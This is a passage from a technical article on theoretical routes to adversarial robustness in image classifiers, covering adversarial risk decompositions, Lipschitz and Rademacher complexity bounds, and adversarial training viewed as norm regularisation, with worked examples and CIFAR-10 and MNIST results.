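# Norm-based complexity and smoothing as theoretical routes to adversarial robustness

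## What is adversarial risk, and in what sense can controlling complexity reduce it?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in image classifiers in 2013, and other researchers soon found it in other kinds of data. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) recount that researchers proposed many defences, that stronger attacks broke a good number of them, and that this led some researchers to seek proofs covering every attack of a stated kind.

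In one family of theoretical arguments, a model is vulnerable because it is too complex, so limiting its complexity should make it safer. Such arguments exist for adversarial training (training on attacked inputs), nuclear-norm regularisation (a penalty that pushes weight matrices towards low rank) and randomised smoothing (taking a vote over noisy copies of the input). But "complex" can mean either that a model reacts strongly to small changes in its input or that the family of models it comes from is rich enough to fit almost any data, and the arguments often switch between these meanings.

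### Attacks, adversarial loss and adversarial risk

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computed whether raising or lowering each pixel value in an ImageNet photograph would increase the loss of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. They then moved every value by 0.007 in the direction that increased the loss, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. A person can't see the difference, but GoogLeNet's label for the photograph changed.

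An attacker with budget ε may replace an input x by any x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, for a chosen norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, which the photograph attack used, ε caps the change to each pixel value, while under the ℓ2 norm it caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, let the attacker inspect the finished model before choosing x′, as does most of the theory. The allowed inputs form a norm ball around x, which only crudely approximates the set of inputs that look the same to a person and leaves out small rotations, for instance.

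Write ℓ(f(x), y) for the loss of model f on an input x with correct label y. The adversarial loss at that example is the highest loss the attacker can cause there, and adversarial risk is its expected value on fresh data:

A(f) = E[ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x′), y) ]

Ordinary risk, R(f), is the same expression with ε = 0. Let Aₙ(f) and Rₙ(f) be the corresponding averages over the n training examples. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made A(f) the quantity that a defence should minimise. Adversarial training attempts this by minimising Aₙ(f).

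The maximum in the definition of adversarial risk matters a great deal because random noise mostly cancels out. A random perturbation is unlikely to line up with the direction a model is sensitive to. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with random noise of size ε, and these networks still misread 86.2% of attacked digits. A network they trained on attacked digits misread 17.9%.

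Researchers usually cannot compute the maximum loss exactly for a deep network, so they search for it, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and moves the input back into the allowed range if it leaves. The result depends on how thoroughly they search. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, one network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Because a search can miss the maximum, measured adversarial risk is a lower bound on the true risk.

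### Two ways to split adversarial risk

Adversarial risk can be written as ordinary risk plus the harm that the attack does:

A(f) = R(f) + [A(f) − R(f)]

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, call the bracketed term the adversarial robustness gap. It is never negative, because the attacker can always leave the input unchanged. For two-class problems, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) shows that when the loss counts errors, the gap is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary.

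The other split compares fresh data with the training set:

A(f) = Aₙ(f) + [A(f) − Aₙ(f)]

*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls the bracketed expression the robust generalisation gap.

The table shows both splits, which add up to the same number. Its data come from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, in which Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways and attacked them with ten steps of PGD at ε = 0.031 in ℓ∞. The table converts their accuracies into error rates by subtraction. Gradient regularisation penalises large gradients of the loss with respect to the input. TRADES, which is related to adversarial training, penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked inputs. The last column estimates sensitivity as the largest ratio found, within the budget, of change in the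 class scores to change in the pixels, averaged over test images.

| Training method | Ordinary risk (%) | Adversarial robustness gap | Adversarial risk (%) | Adversarial error on training set (%) | Robust generalisation gap | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.19 | 93.81 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 425.7 |
| Gradient regularisation | 19.26 | 59.42 | 78.68 | 74.74 | 3.94 | 28.5 |
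| Adversarial training | 16.49 | 40.00 | 56.49 | 6.55 | 49.94 | 26.2 |
| TRADES (β = 6) | 15.54 | 35.88 | 51.42 | 8.77 | 42.65 | 13.1 |

The ordinary network has a robust generalisation gap of zero because, under attack, it fails on every training and test image. Adversarial training more than halved the adversarial robustness gap but raised the robust generalisation gap to 50 points. Either network can therefore look good if only one of these gaps is reported.

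The robust generalisation gap can also widen within a single training run. Rice and colleagues found that robust test error on CIFAR-10 rose from 43.2% to 51.4% while adversarial loss on the training set kept falling. Later methods have narrowed the gap. Xiao and colleagues report robust accuracy of nearly 100% on the training set and 47% on the test set for early adversarial training, compared with around 80% and 60% for later work. About 20 points of this roughly 33-point reduction came from lower training accuracy, and only 13 came from higher test accuracy.

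### Sensitivity

A function's Lipschitz constant L is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. Suppose that the loss, as a function of the input, has Lipschitz constant L in the attacker's norm. No change of size ε can then raise it by more than Lε at any example, and taking the average gives

A(f) − R(f) ≤ Lε

With L = 2 and ε = 0.031, the adversarial robustness gap is at most 0.062. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound is vacuous once L exceeds 1/ε, about 32 here, because the gap cannot exceed 1 anyway.

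The loss that counts errors jumps at the decision boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The argument therefore has to use the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. If each score has Lipschitz constant L, an attack of size ε can lower the correct score by at most Lε and raise any other score by at most Lε, so a margin above 2Lε keeps the prediction safe. A small L is not enough without the margin, because dividing all the scores by ten also divides L by ten but changes no prediction. Differences in margin may well explain why gradient regularisation and adversarial training have nearly equal sensitivity in the table but differ by 19 points in their adversarial robustness gaps, though the sensitivity figures are only estimates from a search.

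The Lipschitz constant of a linear score ⟨w, x⟩ is the dual norm of w, which is the largest inner product of w with any vector whose norm is at most 1. If w = (3, 1), an ℓ∞ attacker's best unit perturbation is (1, 1), which moves the score by 3 + 1 = 4. This is the ℓ1 norm of w, since ℓ1 is the dual of ℓ∞. An ℓ2 attacker's best unit perturbation points along w and moves the score by √10 ≈ 3.16, which is the ℓ2 norm of w, since ℓ2 is its own dual.

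A layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix, and a matrix has singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. Three norms summarise them:

- The spectral norm is the largest singular value, s₁.
- The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
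- The nuclear norm is their plain sum. It serves as a convex stand-in for the rank, the number of singular values that are not zero.

The diagonal matrix diag(3, 1) has spectral norm 3, Frobenius norm √10 ≈ 3.16 and nuclear norm 4. It sends (1, 0) to (3, 0) and stretches no vector by more than a factor of 3, so the spectral norm is exactly the layer's Lipschitz constant in ℓ2. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) uses this fact as the starting point for whole networks. The Frobenius and nuclear norms are never smaller than the spectral norm, so they only give upper bounds on sensitivity.

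### Capacity

Sensitivity belongs to a single trained function. Capacity belongs to the class of functions that training could have produced, and Rademacher complexity is the usual measure of it. Take the n training examples z₁, …, zₙ, each an input with its label, and flip a fair coin for each to get random signs r₁, …, rₙ, all +1 or −1. Then ask how well the best-matching function h in a class H can line up with those signs, and average over the coin flips:

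Rad(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ rᵢ h(zᵢ) ]

A class with one function scores 0, since a fixed function cannot be chosen to match random signs. A class holding only the constants 0 and 1 scores 0.25 on two examples and about 0.04 on a hundred. A class that can produce every pattern of zeros and ones scores 0.5 for any number of examples, which is the maximum for functions with values between 0 and 1.

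Now let H be the class of losses ℓ(f(x), y) as f ranges over the allowed models, with every loss in [0, 1]. The standard bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every f in the class satisfies

R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + 2 Rad(H) + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05 the last term is about 0.018, so nearly everything hangs on Rad(H). Yin and colleagues point out that the same inequality holds with adversarial losses throughout. The left side becomes A(f), the training term becomes Aₙ(f), and the complexity term becomes adversarial Rademacher complexity, the Rademacher complexity of the worst-case losses. That gives an upper bound on the robust generalisation gap. (Information-theoretic bounds do a similar job with the mutual information between the training data and the learned weights.)

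If we take the table's PGD figures at face value, adversarial training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images left a robust generalisation gap of about 0.50. For the bound to hold there, adversarial Rademacher complexity must be at least (0.50 − 0.018)/2, or 0.24, which is about half the value at which the bound becomes vacuous. High complexity does not prove that a given model generalises badly, because the bound has to cover the worst function in the class and training may have found a much better one.

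### Why limiting one does not limit the other

A low-capacity classifier can still be extremely sensitive to adversarial perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a very simple classifier, to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean test digits. When each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to ε = 0.25, it misclassified 99%, although people could still read the digits. Changing one pixel affects the classifier's score only slightly, but an image has hundreds of pixels, and the attacker can choose changes that all move the score in the same direction.

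A class of functions with low sensitivity can also have enormous capacity. Take n points that all lie at least 2r apart and label each +1 or −1 at random. Some function with Lipschitz constant 1/r fits all the labels, because they differ by at most 2 over a distance of at least 2r. The class of all such functions can therefore fit any labelling of the points, for any n. Yang and colleagues use the same separation to prove that if different classes lie at least 2r apart, some function with Lipschitz constant 1/r classifies every point correctly and withstands every attack of size up to r. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞, nearly seven times the usual attack budget. But the function Yang and colleagues construct uses the distance from an input to the full set of possible images in each class, which no finite training set provides.

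This complicates the common summary, repeated by Luo and colleagues, that the generalisation gap scales with Rademacher complexity, which in turn scales with the Lipschitz constant. Their explicit bound for a function with Lipschitz constant K is √2·K times the largest ℓ1 norm of any input, and it does not shrink as the sample size n grows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so if they average 0.5, the bound exceeds 2,000 at K = 1, even though the loss cannot exceed 1. We can therefore infer little about generalisation from a small Lipschitz constant unless the function class is also restricted in some other way.

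In linear classifiers, the two meanings of complexity rise and fall together because the norm of the weight vector governs both, but this intuition transfers poorly to neural networks. Yang and colleagues note that their smoother networks generalised worse. They also tried dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random units during training. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, dropout cut the robust generalisation gap from 49.94 to 44.05 points, but robust test accuracy fell slightly, from 43.51% to 43.07%. With TRADES at β = 6, it cut the gap by 16 points and raised robust accuracy by nearly 4 points.

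At the extreme, a model that always gives the same answer has no sensitivity and no capacity. Both of its gaps are zero, but it is wrong 90% of the time on ten equally common classes. Mądry and colleagues found that this can happen in practice, when small networks trained against PGD collapse into predicting one fixed class.

### What each method claims to reduce

Adversarial training finds the worst perturbation of each training example and trains the model on the perturbed examples. This is claimed to reduce the adversarial robustness gap. For linear models the claim can be stated exactly, because the worst attack of size ε lowers the margin by ε times the dual norm of the weights.

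Nuclear-norm regularisation adds a multiple of the sum of the weight matrices' singular values to the training loss, which drives small singular values to zero. The natural claim is that this limits capacity, and so the robust generalisation gap. However, a low-rank matrix can still stretch inputs a long way in one direction, and Barsbey and colleagues saw robust accuracy fall as they strengthened the penalty at a fixed Frobenius norm.

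Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an input and returns the class that a base classifier predicts most often for them. It is intended to narrow the adversarial robustness gap, and it provides a certified radius, a distance from the input within which the smoothed prediction provably cannot change.

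## Why does adversarial training act like a penalty on norms?

For a linear classifier, adversarial training is exactly equivalent to ordinary training with a multiple of a norm of the weights subtracted from every margin. A similar argument holds only approximately for deep networks, and the approximation is least accurate for the networks most vulnerable to attack.

### The linear case

Take two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a classifier that predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. Its margin on an example is y⟨w, x⟩, which is positive when the prediction is right. (This agrees with the earlier definition of margin if the two classes have scores ½⟨w, x⟩ and −½⟨w, x⟩.) An attacker who adds δ to the input changes the margin to

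y⟨w, x + δ⟩ = y⟨w, x⟩ + y⟨w, δ⟩

The attacker has no influence on the first term and wants the second to be as negative as possible. If ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm of w, a budget of ε allows an inner product ⟨w, δ⟩ of up to ε‖w‖∗. The attacker can also reverse the sign of δ at no cost, so the same amount is available against either label. Hence

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y⟨w, x + δ⟩ = y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖∗

The logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) for margin m, always rises as the margin falls. The perturbation that minimises the margin therefore also maximises the loss, and the adversarial loss is

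log(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩ + ε‖w‖∗))

Suppose a linear classifier has weights w = (3, −1), and the input x = (1, 0.5) has label y = +1. The clean margin is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. With an attack budget of ε = 0.2, an ℓ∞ attacker moves each coordinate by 0.2 against the sign of its weight, which changes x to (0.8, 0.7) and reduces the margin to 2.4 − 0.7 = 1.7. The drop of 0.8 is ε times the ℓ1 norm of w, which is 4. An ℓ2 attacker moves x a distance of 0.2 in the direction opposite to w, to about (0.81, 0.56). The margin falls by ε times the ℓ2 norm of w, or 0.2 × √10 ≈ 0.63, to about 1.87. The logistic loss rises from about 0.079 to 0.168 under the ℓ∞ attack and to 0.144 under the ℓ2 attack.

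The worst perturbation depends on w and y but not on x, so the same perturbation is worst for every example of a class. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) gives the formula for this perturbation for any ℓp budget. The derivation works for any norm. For example, if the inputs are matrices and the budget caps the spectral norm of the change, the dual norm is the nuclear norm.

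### How this differs from weight decay

Weight decay, the most common penalty on weights, adds a multiple of ‖w‖₂² to the training loss. It shrinks the weights by the same fraction at every step, whatever the data look like. In adversarial training the norm sits inside the loss, so its influence depends on how well the model already does on each example. Holding the clean margin fixed, the derivative of the adversarial loss with respect to ‖w‖∗ is

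ε / (1 + exp(y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖∗))

This is ε times the probability the model gives to the wrong class under attack. The table shows its value for w = (3, −1) under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.2, for examples with different clean margins. If the penalty ε‖w‖₁ were simply added to the loss, the last column would be 0.2 in every row.

| Clean margin | Margin under attack | Ordinary loss | Adversarial loss | Pull on the norm |
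|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 0.00005 | 0.00010 | 0.00002 |
| 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.079 | 0.168 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.474 | 0.854 | 0.115 |
| −2.5 | −3.3 | 2.579 | 3.336 | 0.193 |

An example with a margin of 10 exerts almost no pull on the norm, and a badly misclassified one exerts nearly the full 0.2.

Adversarial training therefore need not keep the weights small. Suppose that every training example keeps a positive margin under attack. Doubling w then doubles all of those margins and lowers the loss. In the worked example, the attacked margin goes from 1.7 to 3.4 and the adversarial loss from 0.168 to 0.033. Further scaling drives the loss towards zero while the norm grows without limit. In this case, adversarial training rewards a large ratio of margin to dual norm. That ratio is the distance from the input to the decision boundary in the attacker's norm, and here it is 2.5/4 = 0.625.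 Adversarial training discourages a large norm itself only when some attacked margins are negative, because scaling up w then increases the loss on those examples.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, put bounds on the size of this effect. For a linear classifier with logistic loss, they show that

(ε/2) × (error rate) × ‖w‖∗ ≤ A(f) − R(f) ≤ ε‖w‖∗

The upper bound holds because the logistic loss never changes faster than the margin, and the lower bound holds because the loss changes at least half as fast as the margin on a misclassified example. The upper bound is nearly exact for the last row of the table, where the loss rises by 0.757 out of a possible 0.8. But the two bounds are far apart for a classifier that makes few mistakes. At the 1.6% error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier for 3s and 7s, the lower bound is only 0.8% of the upper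 one. So adversarial training acts much like a penalty on the dual norm when the classifier fits badly, but the description is rather loose when it fits well. Suggala and colleagues cite older work by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor on support vector machines, where robust training equals training with an added penalty, but only under extra conditions on the data and the perturbations.

Weight decay also penalises the wrong norm if the attacker works in ℓ∞. Suggala and colleagues construct a case in which this matters a great deal. Each class is a Gaussian cloud with unit noise in every coordinate, and only k of the d coordinates carry any information about the label. The classifier uses the best possible weights on those k coordinates but also puts a weight of ±1/√(d − k) on each of the others. If the informative weights have ℓ2 norm 3 and there are 10,000 useless coordinates, the useless weights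 add just 1 to a squared ℓ2 norm of 9, so weight decay barely registers them. The clean error rate is about 0.22%, against 0.13% for the best possible classifier. But the ℓ1 norm of the useless weights is 100. An ℓ∞ attacker who changes only the useless coordinates, by 0.18 each, lowers every margin by 18 when the average margin is 9, and about 99.8% of predictions are then wrong. Adversarial training in ℓ∞ would penalise those weights heavily. (The same dual norm enters the generalisation bounds for linear classes.)

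### From linear classifiers to networks

A network is not linear in its input, but over a short enough distance it nearly is. The first-order expansion of the loss around x is

ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ≈ ℓ(f(x), y) + ⟨∇ₓℓ, δ⟩

where ∇ₓℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The right-hand side is linear in δ, so the previous argument applies with ∇ₓℓ in place of w, and the largest value within the budget is

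ℓ(f(x), y) + ε‖∇ₓℓ‖∗

To first order, adversarial training adds a penalty on the dual norm of the input gradient. For an ℓ∞ attacker, this norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient over all pixels. The penalty depends on the weights only through the function's slope at the training inputs.

The approximation can fail even when the classifier is linear, because the logistic loss is curved. In the worked example, the input gradient has ℓ1 norm 0.303, so the predicted loss at ε = 0.2 is 0.079 + 0.061 = 0.140, while the true loss is 0.168. At ε = 1, the predicted loss is 0.382, which would still mean a correct classification, but the true loss is 1.70 and the true margin is −1.5, so the example is misclassified.

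The failure is worse for very confident models. Multiplying w by ten changes no prediction and moves no decision boundary, but it raises the clean margin to 25 and lowers the norm of the loss gradient to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a gradient penalty is almost zero. Yet an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.7 still makes the margin negative, at −3, just as it would have with the original margin of 2.5. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, object to penalising the loss gradient on the grounds that it can be small because the loss is small, while the gradient of the model's scores remains large.

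They penalise the Jacobian instead, which is the matrix J of derivatives of every class score with respect to every input value. For an ℓ2 attack, the argument has three steps. The first-order rise in the loss is at most ε times the ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient. That norm is at most L‖J‖F, where ‖J‖F is the Frobenius norm of J and L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the scores, which is at most √2 for cross-entropy, the usual multi-class loss. Finally, any number a is at most (1 + a²)/2, which gives

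first-order robust loss ≤ ℓ(f(x), y) + ε/2 + (ε/2) L²‖J‖F²

For an ℓ∞ attack, the corresponding penalty is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of J. In experiments on handwritten digits, Wu and Li found that minimising the penalised loss reduced adversarial loss, and that smaller Jacobian norms were associated with better generalisation both with and without attacks.

This is an upper bound on an approximation, so the true robust loss can exceed it. A unit that is switched off at a training input contributes nothing to J there, even if changing one pixel by 0.01 would switch it on and flip the prediction. Wu and Li multiply the penalty by an adjustable factor because the bound may otherwise regularise too strongly. With any factor below 1, the penalised loss is no longer guaranteed to bound even the first-order approximation.

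Suggala and colleagues have a bound for nonlinear classifiers that holds without approximation. For two classes and logistic loss,

A(f) − R(f) ≤ ε E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖∇f(x + δ)‖∗ ]

This bound uses the steepest gradient anywhere within the attacker's reach, whereas Wu and Li use the gradient at the training input. It would therefore account for the unit that is switched off. Finding the steepest point in the ball is about as hard as finding the worst attack, so the bound is more useful for understanding than for training. A model with small gradients has a small adversarial robustness gap, but training to reduce the gap doesn't necessarily produce small gradients everywhere.

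### What adversarial training does to a network's slope

Roth and colleagues prove an equivalence under stricter conditions. In a network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, the input space divides into regions on which the network is exactly linear. If the whole attack ball around x fits inside one region, a perturbation δ changes the scores by exactly Jδ. If the attacker's goal is to move the scores as far as possible in an ℓq norm, with an ℓp budget of ε, the largest change they can achieve is ε times the (p, q)-operator norm of J. This norm is the largest ℓq length that J can give to a vector of ℓp length 1, and for p = q = 2 it is the spectral norm.

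They then show that PGD, in the limit of very large steps, performs the same computation as the power method, a standard algorithm for finding the direction that a matrix stretches most. Each step of PGD runs the network forwards, which multiplies by J, and then backwards, which multiplies by the transpose of J. Repeating this turns almost any starting direction towards the most-stretched one. For example, if J = diag(3, 1) and the backward pass starts from the score direction (1, 3), the first step gives the input direction (1, 1), which J stretches by a factor of 2.24. The second step gives (9, 1), which J stretches by a factor of 2.98, close to the maximum of 3.

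This explains why a penalty on the input gradient tends to protect less well than adversarial training, since a single gradient amounts to one step of the power method and can miss the most dangerous direction. It fits the CIFAR-10 results of Yang and colleagues, where gradient regularisation left a much higher adversarial risk than adversarial training. But the theorem assumes an attacker who maximises the distance between clean and attacked scores, while the attacker in standard adversarial training maximises cross-entropy, which depends on the label.

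Single linear regions can be tiny, so Roth and colleagues tested whether the equivalence holds beyond them, using a seven-layer convolutional network and a larger residual network on CIFAR-10. They compared adversarial training with a direct penalty on the spectral norm of J at the training inputs, and with a "global" penalty on the spectral norms of the weight matrices. They tuned both penalties so that clean test accuracy matched that of the adversarially trained network. Adversarial training and the direct penalty made networks about equally robust to ten-step attacks, and both greatly reduced the singular values of the Jacobian. The global penalty had almost no effect on the singular values and added little robustness.

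Adversarially trained networks also stayed close to linear out to the perturbation size used in training. Ordinary networks did not, and their largest singular value grew quickly as the input moved away from the data point. The first-order theory is therefore fairly accurate for networks that adversarial training has already smoothed, but poor for the ordinary networks the argument starts from.

Both successful methods enlarged the linear regions around real images but had no effect around random points in the input space. Adversarial training therefore lowers the network's sensitivity near the data and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. The norm it controls is local, and a small local norm does not imply small weights or a small Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

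### Less confident solutions

Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, studied how this kind of regularisation affects ordinary predictions. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes), using ten-step PGD in ℓ∞ with budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. They then compared margins, losses and the singular values of the weight matrices across budgets. The table shows their results for a 56-layer network. They report robust accuracy as a share of the images classified correctly before the attack, so the last column multiplies that share by clean accuracy to give robust accuracy over all test images.

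| Data | Training budget | Clean training accuracy (%) | Clean test accuracy (%) | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 99.51 | 88.86 | 0.014 | 0.683 | 58.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 98.45 | 87.51 | 0.043 | 0.649 | 57.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 95.97 | 84.89 | 0.105 | 0.650 | 61.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | 88.73 | 61.31 | 0.357 | 2.063 | 18.7 |
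| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 86.97 | 60.87 | 0.413 | 2.106 | 24.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16/255 | 82.17 | 59.43 | 0.570 | 1.978 | 29.0 |

On CIFAR-10, raising the budget from its smallest value to its largest lowered clean test accuracy by four points, but the test loss fell slightly. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the margins, which bunched more tightly around zero as the budget grew. The networks made more mistakes but fewer confident ones, and confident mistakes dominate the loss. Correct predictions also became less confident, which raised the training loss. This rise was the main reason the gap between test and training loss shrank from 0.669 to 0.545. The gap in error rates grew slightly, from 10.65 to 11.08 points.

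Wen and colleagues attribute that discrepancy to spare capacity, and tested this by also capping the spectral norm of every weight matrix at 1. With the cap, the gap in error rates fell from 6.44 to 4.76 points as the budget rose, and at the two larger budgets the networks were more accurate than those without it, both with and without attacks. Adversarial training evidently did not regularise the networks enough to make an explicit limit on the weights redundant.

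Wen and colleagues' explanation of the mechanism is less well supported. The singular values within most layers became more equal as the budget grew. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of these values fell in some layers between the smallest and largest budgets, by about 0.12 on average in those layers, from typical values of around 1. Wen and colleagues infer that the layers respond more evenly to changes in all directions. But an even response can still be large. For example, a matrix whose singular values all equal 10 stretches every perturbation tenfold. They also measured how much an attack of size 4/255 raised the loss on CIFAR-10, and the average increase fell from 0.134 to 0.089. Some of that fall could come from smaller scores overall, which would reduce margins and loss changes together without moving the decision boundary.

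*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) later compared robust and ordinary models and also found that the robust ones were less confident overall, but it treats this as a benefit. Users can reject a robust model's low-confidence predictions, which catches errors on clean images and some attacked ones. The paper also found that changing the activation function or the downsampling method altered confidence, so adversarial training is not the only influence on it.

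Low confidence is not itself evidence of robustness, though, and neither is high confidence. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) examined models whose confidence was far too high or far too low, including some produced by adversarial training methods. Dividing all of a model's scores by a constant, called the temperature, changes only its confidence. For overconfident models, choosing the temperature by ordinary calibration significantly reduced measured robustness. For an underconfident model, getting this drop required searching for a temperature that helped the attack. The decision boundaries were just as vulnerable before rescaling, but the attacks had failed to find the weak points. The worked example showed a similar problem, where the gradient almost vanished when w grew tenfold. Wen and colleagues measured robustness with a ten-step gradient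 attack and did not report rescaling the scores first, so their robust accuracies are best read as upper limits.

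## How much harder is robust learning for linear classifiers?

An ℓ∞ attack adds a term to the Rademacher complexity of a two-class linear classifier, and the size of this term is known to within a small constant factor. The term grows with the attack budget, and it also grows with the input dimension unless the weights are constrained in ℓ1 norm. Whether it matters in practice depends mostly on how long the perturbations are compared with the inputs.

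### Deriving the bound

Take all linear classifiers with ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, and a loss that never rises with the margin and never changes more than L times as fast as the margin. By a standard inequality, the complexity of the losses is then at most L times the complexity of the margins, so we can work with margins. Without an attack, that complexity is

Rad = (1/n) E[ max over w of ⟨w, u⟩ ], where u = Σ rᵢyᵢxᵢ

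The maximum equals W times the dual norm of u. An ℓ∞ attack subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from every margin, so with S = Σ rᵢ, the sum of the random signs, the adversarial version is

Rad_adv = (1/n) E[ max over w of (⟨w, u⟩ − εS‖w‖₁) ]

The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the separate maxima. The first part gives back the ordinary complexity. The second part is at most ε|S| times the largest ℓ1 norm in the class, which is W·d^(1−1/p) and belongs to a vector whose entries all have the same size. Since |S| averages at most √n, we get the upper bound of Yin and colleagues:

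Rad_adv ≤ Rad + εW·d^(1−1/p)/√n

The attack's term can be halved, because S is positive as often as it is negative, and when S is positive, the best choice for the second part is w = 0, which contributes nothing.

An upper bound that grows with dimension might only reflect a clumsy proof, so Yin and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For some constant c between 0 and 1,

Rad_adv ≥ max( Rad, cεW·d^(1−1/p)/√n )

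To see why, we can pair each sequence of signs with its reverse. This changes S to −S, and by symmetry we can keep u as it is. For any w, the quantities being maximised in the two cases add up to 2⟨w, u⟩, so the average of the two maxima is at least the ordinary maximum, which gives the first half of the lower bound. For the second half, the attack's term is positive in one of the two cases. Equal-sized weights, with the sign that makes ⟨w, u⟩ non-negative, then achieve at least ε|S|W·d^(1−1/p), while w = 0 achieves zero in the other case. Since |S| averages at least √(n/2), c can be 1/(2√2), or about 0.35.

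The dependence on dimension is therefore real for every p above 1, at least for the worst classifier in the class, but it appears only in norm-based bounds. Yin and colleagues cite a result by Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal that an attack does not increase the VC dimension of linear classifiers (the largest number of points they can label in every possible way). The VC dimension already grows with d without an attack, so a penalty from the attack is less likely to appear in it.

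### What the numbers say

MNIST has n = 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each with d = 784 pixels. With ε = 0.1 and W = 1, the attack's term under an ℓ2 constraint is 0.1 × 28/245 ≈ 0.011. Under an ℓ1 constraint it is 0.1/245 ≈ 0.0004, 28 times smaller.

This comparison overstates the advantage of the ℓ1 constraint, because equal W does not mean equal ability to fit the data. A classifier that weights all 784 pixels equally and has ℓ2 norm 1 has ℓ1 norm 28, so an ℓ1 constraint needs W = 28 to allow it, which removes the saving. The ordinary complexity changes too. The table uses standard upper bounds for it, with pixel values up to 1 and images of ℓ2 norm up to 10. Each row assumes that the classifier we want has ℓ2 norm 1 and spreads its weight equally over some number of pixels.

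| Pixels used | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 constraint: ordinary + attack | ℓ1 constraint: ordinary + attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.041 + 0.011 | 0.016 + 0.0004 |
| 49 | 7 | 0.041 + 0.011 | 0.110 + 0.003 |
| 784 | 28 | 0.041 + 0.011 | 0.438 + 0.011 |

On these figures, the ℓ1 constraint gives the smaller total only if about ten pixels are enough, so it's a good choice only when a sparse classifier works well.

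The ℓ2 column also gives a rough idea of how much extra data robustness requires. The largest perturbation has ℓ2 length ε√d = 2.8, and the attack affects the bound roughly as longer inputs would. With the halved attack term, keeping the complexity bound at its pre-attack value takes about 30% more examples if the images have norm 10, and nearly six times as many if they have norm 1.

Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers adversarially on 1,000 MNIST images at three sizes, with 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels, and found that the robust generalisation gap grew with the number of pixels. They made the largest version by replacing each pixel with four pixels of half its value, to keep the ℓ2 norm of each image fixed. For a classifier that gives those four pixels equal weights, an attack of size ε on the large image does the same damage as one of size 2ε on the original. So the experiment supports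 the formula, but it doesn't separate the effect of higher dimension from that of a relatively stronger attack. If the pixels had kept their full values, the norm of the images would have doubled along with √d, and the ordinary complexity bound would have grown in proportion.

The upper bound worsens quickly when there are more than two classes. For K classes, a norm limit of W on each class's weights and a required margin of γ, Yin and colleagues obtain an attack term of 2εWK^(3/2)·d^(1−1/p)/(γ√n). With ten classes, γ = 1 and the other values as before, this term is 0.72 under an ℓ2 constraint and 0.026 under an ℓ1 constraint. They prove no matching lower bound for the multiclass case, so the 0.72 may be due more to a loose proof than to the difficulty of the problem.

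### Other attacks, and another route to the same bound

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the result from ℓ∞ attacks to attacks measured in any ℓs norm. Their upper bound on the attack's term is

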